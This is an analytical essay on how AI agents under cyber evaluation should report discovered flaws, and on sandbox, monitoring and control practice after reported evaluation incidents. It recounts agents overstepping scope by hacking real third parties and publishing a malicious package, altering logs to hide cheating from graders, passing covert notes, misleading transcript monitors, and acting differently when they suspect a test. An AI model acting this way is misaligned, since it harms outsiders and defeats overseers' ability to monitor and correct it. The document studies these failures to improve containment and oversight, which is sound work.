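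These cases are weaker evidence against direct reporting than they seem. In each, the maintainers already knew about the flaw, and the trouble came from a public patch or from careless people, so sending the first report through an evaluator would not have prevented it. An agent could itself leak a flaw by posting it to a project's public bug list instead of sending it to the private address, and it could not take the post down after its run. A sending tool restricted to private addresses would prevent that mistake.

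### An agent that can email a maintainer can email anyone

This objection is harder to answer. If the agent could email anyone, it could contact journalists, other companies or other agents, and an attacker who had misled it could extract anything it could read. Contact with maintainers also carries risks. Willison quotes an official account of a test in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 contacted a real open-source maintainer to deceive them.

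Supporters of the monitor design reply that coding agents usually have network access already and could use it to smuggle out secrets, yet this has caused few problems in practice. That may be true of an agent on a programmer's laptop, but a sealed test relies on having no connection for protection, and the evaluator may have switched off the model's other safeguards.

The evaluator could provide a much narrower tool, perhaps one that sends only plain text, once per finding, to a list of private security addresses that the evaluator compiled before the run. This would remove most of the danger, although the agent could still include secrets in the text or try to manipulate the reader. The agent would then be using a reporting channel that its evaluator had opened, which both Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents appear to allow. It would no longer be deciding for itself to break the isolation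 rule, so people who hold the first view would have little to object to in principle.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reach a similar position from older engineering practice. Security engineers design systems to fail safely, so by default a hacking agent should be unable to send data out without a human overseer's explicit authorisation. They also find that responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does the testing, because the user, the company behind the model and the builder of the surrounding tools all contribute. A maintainer who lost a week to an agent's false alarm might not know whom to complain to unless a named person had approved the message.

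### Can an agent meet the conditions for whistleblowing?

An agent that bypasses its evaluator to warn the maintainer resembles a whistleblower. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as someone who reveals serious wrongdoing in their own organisation to a party they are not authorised to contact. A bug in someone else's library is not wrongdoing by the evaluator, but it may be wrongdoing if the evaluator learns of the bug and conceals it. The ethics of whistleblowing therefore applies mainly to what the agent may do after it has told the evaluator and the evaluator has not acted.

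The business ethicist Richard De George proposed five conditions for going outside, which TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out for engineering students:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has told her immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. She has exhausted the other internal routes, or as many as the danger makes reasonable.
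4. She has evidence that would convince an impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going outside will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

The agent that crashed an image library through its colour-profile code has better evidence than most whistleblowers, because anyone can repeat the crash. A maintainer who received that evidence could probably fix the flaw. It is less clear how serious the harm would be, since reading past the end of a buffer can expose passwords or merely close the program. But the agent almost certainly fails the second and third conditions. Its run may end within hours, before an engineer has opened its note. Even if that note was its only internal route, an engineer who hasn't read it hasn't refused to act.

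In exceptional cases, an agent could come close to satisfying all five conditions. It might find a record showing that an earlier agent reported the same crash six months ago and that the current release still has the flaw, or a manager might tell it that the company intends to keep the flaw secret. Many people would approve if a human employee sent the warning in these circumstances. But the agent would still have to be right that the record or the manager was genuine, and either might be part of the test.

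Michael Davis bases the duty on complicity rather than the prevention of harm. He argues that people who have contributed to a wrong should reveal it so that they do not share in the guilt. This argument suits an agent that has broken into a live system better than one that has crashed a library, because the agent that broke in did part of the damage itself. PortSwigger's *ethicsfirst maintaining ethical behavior across the cybersecurity industry* reports that FIRST's code also includes a duty to inform those affected by a security incident. But the agent had no permission to be in the system, and a message from it would be another unauthorised contact. A person who could read the logs and answer questions would serve the owner better.

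Researchers who defend whistleblowing by AI systems mostly want it to go through approved channels. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that some agents have a duty to report severe wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them, but they reject "random snitching" and improvised emails. They propose three levels of reporting: internal compliance, then an independent auditor, then a regulator. A report must start with internal compliance unless the policy classes the case as urgent, and it can move up a level if the internal office fails to act within set limits. Maintainers are not among the recipients, presumably because Slavkovik and colleagues had corporate misconduct in mind rather than software bugs.

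*AIs as Whistleblowers* recommends reporting channels for AI systems that work inside AI companies, and training in how to use them. It suggests that external channels may be needed too, because internal ones can fail when the misconduct reaches high enough in the company. It leaves open whether an AI should contact an outside body when no approved channel exists. An evaluated agent that has found an ordinary bug should not do so, at least while agents cannot tell whether an evaluator is negligent or just busy.

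### Forwarded and escrowed reports

The direct-report view is right that something more should happen if nobody reads the agent's note. Several designs try to get the warning out without letting the agent act however it chooses.

| Design | Who releases the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A mailbox at the evaluator that forwards findings to maintainers | An engineer at the evaluator | Anthropic and OpenAI review AI findings before sending them, but neither seems to have announced a mailbox for agents under test |
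| Vilius's service | Software, within minutes | Running on a small scale |
| Syed and Khan's approval system | A responsible human reviewer | Prototype, tried on invented cases |
| An independent coordinator | The coordinator's staff | Exists for software flaws, though not specifically for agents under test |
| Escrow with a deadline | A third party, if the evaluator does nothing | An idea only |

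The forwarding mailbox is the simplest option. It needs no new institution, but it works only if the engineer has the time and permission to forward the findings.

Syed and Khan address a different weakness, which is that an approval can remain in force after the facts behind it have changed. In their design, an AI may summarise the evidence, suggest recipients and draft the message, but it cannot sign as a human. The reviewer's approval expires, and it covers only one version of the evidence, one text and one set of recipients. If any of these changes, the system blocks the message until a reviewer approves it again. An agent with permission to write to a maintainer could not use it to write to a journalist.

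They also require less evidence for a private warning than for publication. Publication requires a strict test like CyberGym's, in which the flaw must appear in the vulnerable version but not in a harmless control or the fixed version. A zero-day has no fixed version yet, so they allow a private report on credible but incomplete evidence, provided that the report states its uncertainty and a person has reviewed it. This seems right, because a mistaken private email only wastes some of a maintainer's time.

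Syed and Khan tested the prototype on 675 cases they had written themselves. It accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. Each time they removed a single safeguard, between 25 and 75 invalid requests got through. These results show that the program enforces its own rules, but Syed and Khan did not test whether reviewers would keep up with real findings. They also deliberately left out an automatic publication timer, so nothing in the design forces a silent reviewer to act.

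Vilius took the opposite approach, with a service that gives vendors seven days to acknowledge a finding and 90 days to resolve it. If a vendor never acknowledges the finding, the service publishes it after 90 days. Vendors first have to register and prove that they control their internet domain, so the scheme is hard to extend to people who have never heard of it. Vilius mentions an agent that found four exposed secret keys in public projects in a single run, and says the maintainers "don't know yet". Automatic publication would also be dangerous for findings from a test, because nobody would have checked whether the flaw was planted, misunderstood or far more serious than the agent thought.

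An independent coordinator could help when the evaluator itself is the obstacle. Employment law offers a precedent, as Kumar and Santoro note in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, because many governments have independent agencies through which employees can make confidential disclosures. For flaws in AI systems, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports in a standard format and route them to every affected company. The more recent *FLARE-AI* (2026) offers a reporting system with a machine-readable format, which agents could presumably fill in easily. Both are meant for flaws in AI models, so somebody would have to adapt them for ordinary bugs found by an AI.

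Escrow would combine the coordinator with a deadline. When an agent files its note, the evaluator's logging system would automatically send a copy to a third party, so the agent would need no connection of its own. The evaluator would then have, say, seven days to show that it had told the maintainer, or that the flaw was planted, already known or absent from the current release. If it did neither, the third party would send the report privately to the maintainer, and the ordinary disclosure deadline would start. Slavkovik and colleagues' rule for an internal office that fails to act is similar.

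If an evaluator ignored a batch like CyberGym's 540 crashes, hundreds of useless reports would go out by default after a week, so the third party would need to run each input against the current release first. The third party would also learn a good deal about what unreleased models can do, so developers might refuse to take part or insist on a coordinator that already handles secrets for them, which would make it less independent.

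## The view that safety should not depend on what the agent reports

Telling the evaluator and warning the maintainer both require an agent that notices a flaw and describes it honestly. A more cautious view is that the evaluator should assume the agent may report nothing, or something false, and should run the test so that outsiders stay safe and staff learn what happened whatever the agent reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, takes this view of sandboxes, writing in its *Incident Report* (2026) that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

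AISI published this view in August 2026, after agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations on the open internet. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own in July. All three then changed how they run cyber evaluations.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

These evaluators learned of the incidents from alerts and old records. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. By then the out-of-scope activity had gone on for up to three days. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 past runs that found incidents dating back to April. The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review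 the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out, and found nothing else as serious. No human team could read that much, so in practice software does most of the monitoring.

What an agent writes can mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts after a run, on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor flagged about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left only the instructions, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

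An agent's reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. In another of the incidents, the same monitor would probably have missed the attack if the agent had not noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. With only one case on each side, it is probably best to run one monitor that sees the reasoning and one that does not, and to investigate when either raises an alarm. Investigators should take an agent's admission of a problem seriously but give little weight to its assurance that nothing is wrong.

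Agents may also tamper with the records of what they did. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. An evaluator that relies on monitoring therefore has to keep its logs where the agent cannot reach them.

### What evaluators changed after July 2026

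AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber tests by default. It now requires staff to justify that access each time, and it is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, the simulated networks that agents attack. It is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-scope action while the test is running, which the general security monitoring that caught the Tor traffic was not designed to do. It is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route.

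OpenAI's plan puts two layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one in the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. An agent that broke through the first would still face the second. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach from a sandbox, so that agents can't use them to bypass both layers.

OpenAI monitors the agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

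That last rule addresses a failure of human judgement. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. A faster alert would not have helped if staff had made the same decision. Under the new rule, they would have to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false.

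Anthropic's first response, on 30 July, was to promise more rigorous checks on its vendors, clearer scope and more continuous monitoring. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out detailed conditions for every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model itself, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
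- Before the real test, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The evaluator confirms that the task can be solved in principle.
- The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are in scope.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches the run, and if the agent goes outside it, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

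Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false, and an agent that believes the claim may decide that the internet it can see is fake.

Anthropic's incidents all happened in an environment built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular blamed a single issue for breaches by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that it told all four companies in late July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests, and the company plans to take this up in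 a white paper. To keep testing Anthropic's pre-release models without cyber safeguards, Irregular will have to meet the new conditions.

Meta does not seem to have published a list of changes comparable to Anthropic's. It attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether the company's sandboxing, real-time detection and process for approving tests with reduced safeguards were adequate.

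The organisations' own accounts show how much of this they had carried out when they wrote:

| Organisation | Done | Under way or promised |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Stopped the affected runs and reviewed all 122 | Network controls for cyber ranges, live monitoring, checks on tasks |
| OpenAI | Removed the service its agents had exploited from the sandboxes; connected its monitors to a paging system | Monitoring of all work in which models use tools; automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert |
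| Anthropic | Installed a live monitor that blocks escape attempts; moved high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes | Repairs to misconfigured sandboxes; further attempts to break its own isolation |
| Irregular | Told the four developers | White paper on internet access |
| Meta | Disclosed the incident | Investigation |

Anthropic had gone furthest in putting its own rules into effect. It resumed outside cyber tests by 31 August, after a pause of several weeks, according to Reuters. It later reported that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors after studying those incidents, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch an agent that tries something new. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI also plans a METR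 review. Both reviews concern what went wrong and might not test whether the new controls work.

### Why a rule without exceptions appeals

An evaluator can check an isolation rule before the test begins, but no comparable check can establish in advance that an agent will judge correctly when an exception applies. Siddik recommends testing every network path out of the environment. Trying to open a public web page from the misconfigured test machines would probably have revealed the problem in minutes. The same misconfiguration affected OpenAI's models in tests that Irregular had meant to isolate, according to a company post quoted by Willison (2026).

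A blocked connection also works regardless of what the agent believes. The agents in Anthropic's incidents mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise, but in a sealed sandbox that mistake would have harmed nobody. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Harmful agents could also use an exception that let helpful ones email maintainers, and it would be hard to tell them apart by filtering outgoing mail. An honest warning and a message meant to trick someone into running malicious code, like those an agent sent in AISI's test, might both be addressed to a maintainer, describe a problem in the code and include a file to run. They differ in what the agent is trying to achieve, which the evaluator cannot observe directly.

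These arguments support technical controls much more than written prohibitions, which an agent can ignore. Written rules are still worth having. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with an added note prohibiting access to the target, the model left the target alone every time. But the reruns covered only one model in one scenario, and the evaluator still needs a technical barrier in case an agent disregards the note.

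One barrier is not enough either, because evaluators run these tests so often. Suppose a sandbox fails in one run out of 100. Over 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's first review, it would fail about 1,410 times. If a second layer failed equally often but independently of the first, both would fail together only about 14 times. These failure rates are invented, and an agent that searches for gaps will do better than chance, but the calculation shows why OpenAI wants independent layers. A second layer adds almost nothing if it depends on the same faulty service as the first.

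### What strict isolation costs

OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that had no direct internet connection. They installed software through an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages, and got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI had blocked the paths behind one such flaw only days earlier. A rule that nothing may leave the sandbox is therefore only as reliable as the software that enforces it and every service the agent can reach. Removing those services makes the sandbox safer, but it takes away tools the agent may need.

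AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it too. An agent that can look up documentation and download tools may succeed where an isolated one fails, so evaluators who test only isolated agents may underestimate a model. Its developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Isolating agents, like giving them internet access, can therefore put people outside the test at risk.

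Partial access is a reasonable compromise for some tests. An evaluator can store the necessary packages and web pages inside the sandbox, or permit connections only to approved sites. Even a connection meant only for downloads needs care, because an agent can hide a message in the address of the page it requests. OpenAI found agents passing notes to one another this way. Anthropic allows internet access for pre-release models only after working with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. That seems a better basis for granting access than whether it would make the test more realistic, since it almost always would.

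Isolation can also make a task impossible, and impossible tasks seem to encourage agents to look for a way out. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not reach. It tried to get internet access through Artifactory. The pattern was similar in ExploitGym, the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory.

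The checks that AISI and Anthropic have adopted should therefore make escapes less likely, but some of AISI's agents went outside their scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task. Also, when an evaluator asks an agent to search current software for unknown flaws, as Wang and colleagues did, nobody can confirm beforehand that any exist, so the agent needs to be able to report that it found none without being penalized.

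The biggest drawback for the software's users is that the new monitors mostly look for agents that probe the sandbox, reach the internet or leave their scope. The agent that crashed an image library through its colour-profile code did none of these, so nothing it did would trigger such a monitor. Detecting findings like this one through monitoring requires a separate process, such as an automatic check on unexplained crashes. None of the evaluators' published changes includes one. Without it, outsiders remain exposed to the flaw the agent found, even though strict isolation protects them from the agent itself.

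### A sealed sandbox can still have a reporting channel

Isolation prevents an agent from contacting outsiders, but it doesn't have to prevent the agent from contacting the evaluator. Anthropic's conditions combine isolation with reporting. When a model tests the sandbox before an evaluation, the evaluator instructs it to stop and report if it escapes. This is useful even if the evaluator doesn't trust the model, because people supervise the attempt and the environment has no internet connection.

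The fourth incident that Anthropic found shows why such a channel has to work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task, and tried to abort. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software running the test. The agent tried to give up seven more times, but the run continued, and the agent eventually broke into a third party's system. A working abort command might have ended the test before the agent did any harm, and the repeated attempts could have warned a person or a monitor that something was wrong.

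A suitable channel could be simple. The agent would have one command to stop and another to submit a short text note, and the evaluator would test both before the run. The notes would go to storage outside the sandbox, where the agent could not edit or delete them. Agents should not be able to read one another's notes, since OpenAI's agents used a shared package service as a message board. Whoever reads the notes should treat them as untrusted, because they might contain false claims or instructions meant to manipulate another AI system.

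Anthropic's internal live monitor ends the task when it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access. That is right for containment, but it could cut off an agent that was about to report a vulnerability it had just found in the sandbox. The evaluator could instead block all further actions but still accept one final note from the agent. An accurate note could help engineers repair the vulnerability sooner, and they would still have the logs and a stopped run if the note was false or never came.

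People who hold this view can therefore welcome an agent's report without relying on it. They would object to the agent emailing a maintainer, even through a narrow tool, because a person can forward the same text from outside the sandbox. The evaluator then has two jobs, containing the agent and passing on what it finds. The changes made since July deal almost entirely with the first.

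## Can an agent tell whether the system it has found is real?

An agent has a duty to warn only if someone real is at risk. Before it writes to a company about an exposed database, it has to judge correctly that the company exists and that the evaluator didn't build the database for the test. Agents that contact outsiders directly have to make this judgment on their own. An agent that tells only its evaluator doesn't need to be sure, because an engineer can check the address against the list of test machines. The question matters much less in a sealed sandbox, where the agent can't reach outside systems.

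The question is easier to answer when the flaw is in a library. The agent that crashed an image library could see that the library was real software with real users, and was unsure only whether the current release had the same flaw. Live systems are harder to judge because evaluators design their fictional companies to look real.

### What the models made of real targets

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's July review, which describes three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs. In these incidents, the evaluator's prompt wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. It also did not specify which systems were in scope, so the models had no list to check a new target against.

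Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, whose task was to attack a fictional company with almost the same name as a real one. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. Then it found the real company's website and wrote that the site was real. It downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted an account, and gave up only after losing access. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason.

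Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea. It had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, because a document in the exercise suggested that the fictional company would install it. Early on, it wrote that PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing there would then be an unacceptable real attack. By its next action, it had concluded that the internet was probably simulated, because it did not recognise the genuine authorities vouching for the websites' identities and because it thought the systems' date, in 2026, was staged. About 1,300 actions later, it published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

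The third model, an unnamed research model about as capable as Mythos 5, reached the internet while looking for its target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It ran tests and wrote tens of thousands of words of reasoning about whether this was the real internet, then concluded that it was a sealed replica. It broke into a neighbouring system, which it assumed was part of the exercise. About 600 actions after its tests, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

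Only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target. In July, Anthropic saw this as consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautioned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Later replays justified that caution. Anthropic replayed the research model from the moment it recognised the company, for up to ten actions at a time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. The chance would be lower if a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on. Anthropic does not know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

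In September, Anthropic added a seventh run, which used an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that could not abort its task. The model never described its surroundings as simulated. It assumed that the machines it found were part of the exercise, and it raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

### Stopping without telling anyone

Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions a model telling anyone that it had reached a real system. The research model concluded in its reasoning that the company was out of scope, and Anthropic learned of the intrusion only through its July review. By stopping, the model spared the company further damage, but the company still did not know that an intruder had downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. The early Opus 4.6 came closest to alerting someone when it repeatedly tried to abort, but it was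 reporting that it could not finish the task, which would not have told anyone about the third party.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR access to the others, so outsiders can check whether anything in them amounted to a report. But the accounts so far are enough to treat recognising a real system and knowing to report it as separate skills, because an agent can recognise a real system and stop without considering that the owner, or its own evaluator, needs to know.

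### The evidence was there

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't reliably act as their developers intend. In September it withdrew much of that defence and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the agent had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, but during the incident the agent had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, although these cover only the period when it was debating whether the system was real. Both models could recognise the evidence, but they interpreted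 it differently in the middle of a task that depended on the answer.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It has not found a definite cause but suggests that, when in doubt, models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

The agent's own estimate is also a poor guide. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers said they might. By the time it published the package, that share was close to zero, although the evidence of real effects had, if anything, grown stronger. The model admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers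 asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes, to see what would make each model stop.

| Change to the transcript | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra evidence that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | Acknowledged more often that the target might be real, but went ahead about as often |
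| One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Mythos 5 | Never published by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Reminder of the scope just before the action | Mythos 5 | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | Stopped in 40% |
| Registration record showing an established business | Opus 4.7 | Almost no change |
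| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | Acted against the target in 23% of replays, down from 69% |
| Statement in the model's own reasoning that the target was real | Research model | Stopped in every replay |

When asked, Opus 4.7 usually said that the company was real and that the model was authorised to access the company's system. It supposed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that nobody had. Better judgement about what was real would not have helped, because its mistake was about permission. Mistakes about permission are also easier to prevent, since an evaluator can list the systems in scope but may not want to reveal which parts of the exercise are simulated.

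AISI's July incident also involved Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

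Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later replayed the run in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted its code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

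Five of the six other models in that comparison also attacked often in situations where, when asked, they said real people would be harmed. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The models' arguments were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, and every one they observed the models make favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file.

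An agent with this bias would send too few direct warnings, because it would conclude that nobody real was at risk in exactly the cases where it was harming someone. The usual worry is that agents will send too many.

An evaluator could use the difference between a model at work and a model answering a question. Whenever an agent reached an unfamiliar system, a program could show the latest results to a fresh copy of the model that had no task to finish, and pause the run if the copy called the system real. Anthropic's 79% makes this look promising, but a copy that called everything real would have scored 100% on the same material. Before relying on this check, an evaluator would need to know how often the copy calls a simulated system real.

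### Newer models are better at spotting tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. This is different from believing that the target is simulated, though the two are easy to confuse. The models in Anthropic's incidents correctly believed they were in a test but mistook the real systems they had reached for simulated ones. A model that gets better at spotting tests could therefore make this mistake more often, if it assumes that nothing in a test is real.

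Conduct seems to have improved since Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the agent could be tempted to attack an uninvolved outsider. In 60% of samples, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such an outsider, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the later Anthropic models suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of samples. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra's behavior was even harder to interpret, because in 89% of its samples it wrote, correctly, that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

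The newer models did worse in Anthropic's own simulations than in the other study. In a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only while writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Part of the difference between the two studies must come from their design, since Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful acts and its testing program tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 did worst in both studies, but neither gives a rate to expect in a real test.

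The trend has continued with the latest releases. For its safety report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed what the model did.

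One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days, with a single task, and calls it very tentative.

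If this holds up, evaluators will find it hard to check whether an agent would report a real flaw. They could plant a flaw and see whether the agent mentions it, but a model that recognises a test of its honesty might report the planted flaw and then keep quiet about a real one in an ordinary capability test, where nobody seems to be watching its conduct.

Investigators may also lose some of the record that made these studies possible. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. In one test,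 described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Deciding whether a website is real probably takes less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a future agent could do it without writing anything down.

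Developers' instructions can help an agent avoid some of this difficulty. Claude's constitution asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and advises that "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema). OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a similar rule on side effects. An agent that followed either document would leave a system alone even if it was unsure whether the system was real.

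### A worked illustration: how sure does the agent need to be?

Suppose that an agent in a capture-the-flag task finds a customer database that may belong to a real company. If the database is simulated, stopping costs 1 unit, for lost progress and someone's time, and continuing costs nothing. If it is real, continuing costs 100 units and stopping avoids that harm. The numbers are invented. With *p* as the chance that the target is real, the expected costs are:

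- stopping: 1 × (1 − *p*)
- continuing: 100 × *p*

Stopping is better when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%.

When Anthropic paused the transcript near the start of Mythos 5's plan and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5%. Asked why it was then proceeding, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less. In this calculation, a 5% probability gives continuing an expected loss of 5 and stopping an expected loss of 0.95. Even at 2%, the expected loss from continuing is about twice that from stopping. The model therefore had a good reason to stop even without believing that the internet was real, although this conclusion depends on how bad the harm would be. If continuing against a real target caused a loss of only 10, the threshold for stopping would be 1/11, about 9%, and an honest estimate of 5% would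 have justified continuing.

Even if an agent with a 1% threshold stops in every realistic exercise, an evaluator can still measure its abilities, because the agent doesn't have to abandon the task. It can pause, ask whether the system is in scope and resume when it has an answer, which keeps the loss from stopping close to 1. The person who answers has to check the actual address, because in Anthropic's incidents the evaluator's general belief that the environment was sealed was wrong.

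Agents may use such an option if they have it. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. After discovering that its target had gone, the model ended the task within four turns every time. When the replay began at the model's debate about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in 40% of cases.

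An agent needs even less certainty to tell the evaluator than to stop. Suppose the burden of reading the agent's note is 0.1 units, a timely warning to the owner would avert 100 units of harm, and the evaluator passes on nine out of ten warnings in time. The note's expected benefit is then 90 × *p* units, so it is worth sending if *p* is above about 0.1%.

Writing to the owner as well is a different calculation. The extra message helps only if the target is real and the evaluator also fails to pass the warning on in time. Let *q* be the chance of that failure, *B* the harm that a timely warning would avert, and *C* the expected cost of an outside message that nobody has reviewed, including false alarms, leaks and the danger of giving the agent a route out. The message is worth sending only if

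*p* × *q* × *B* > *C*.

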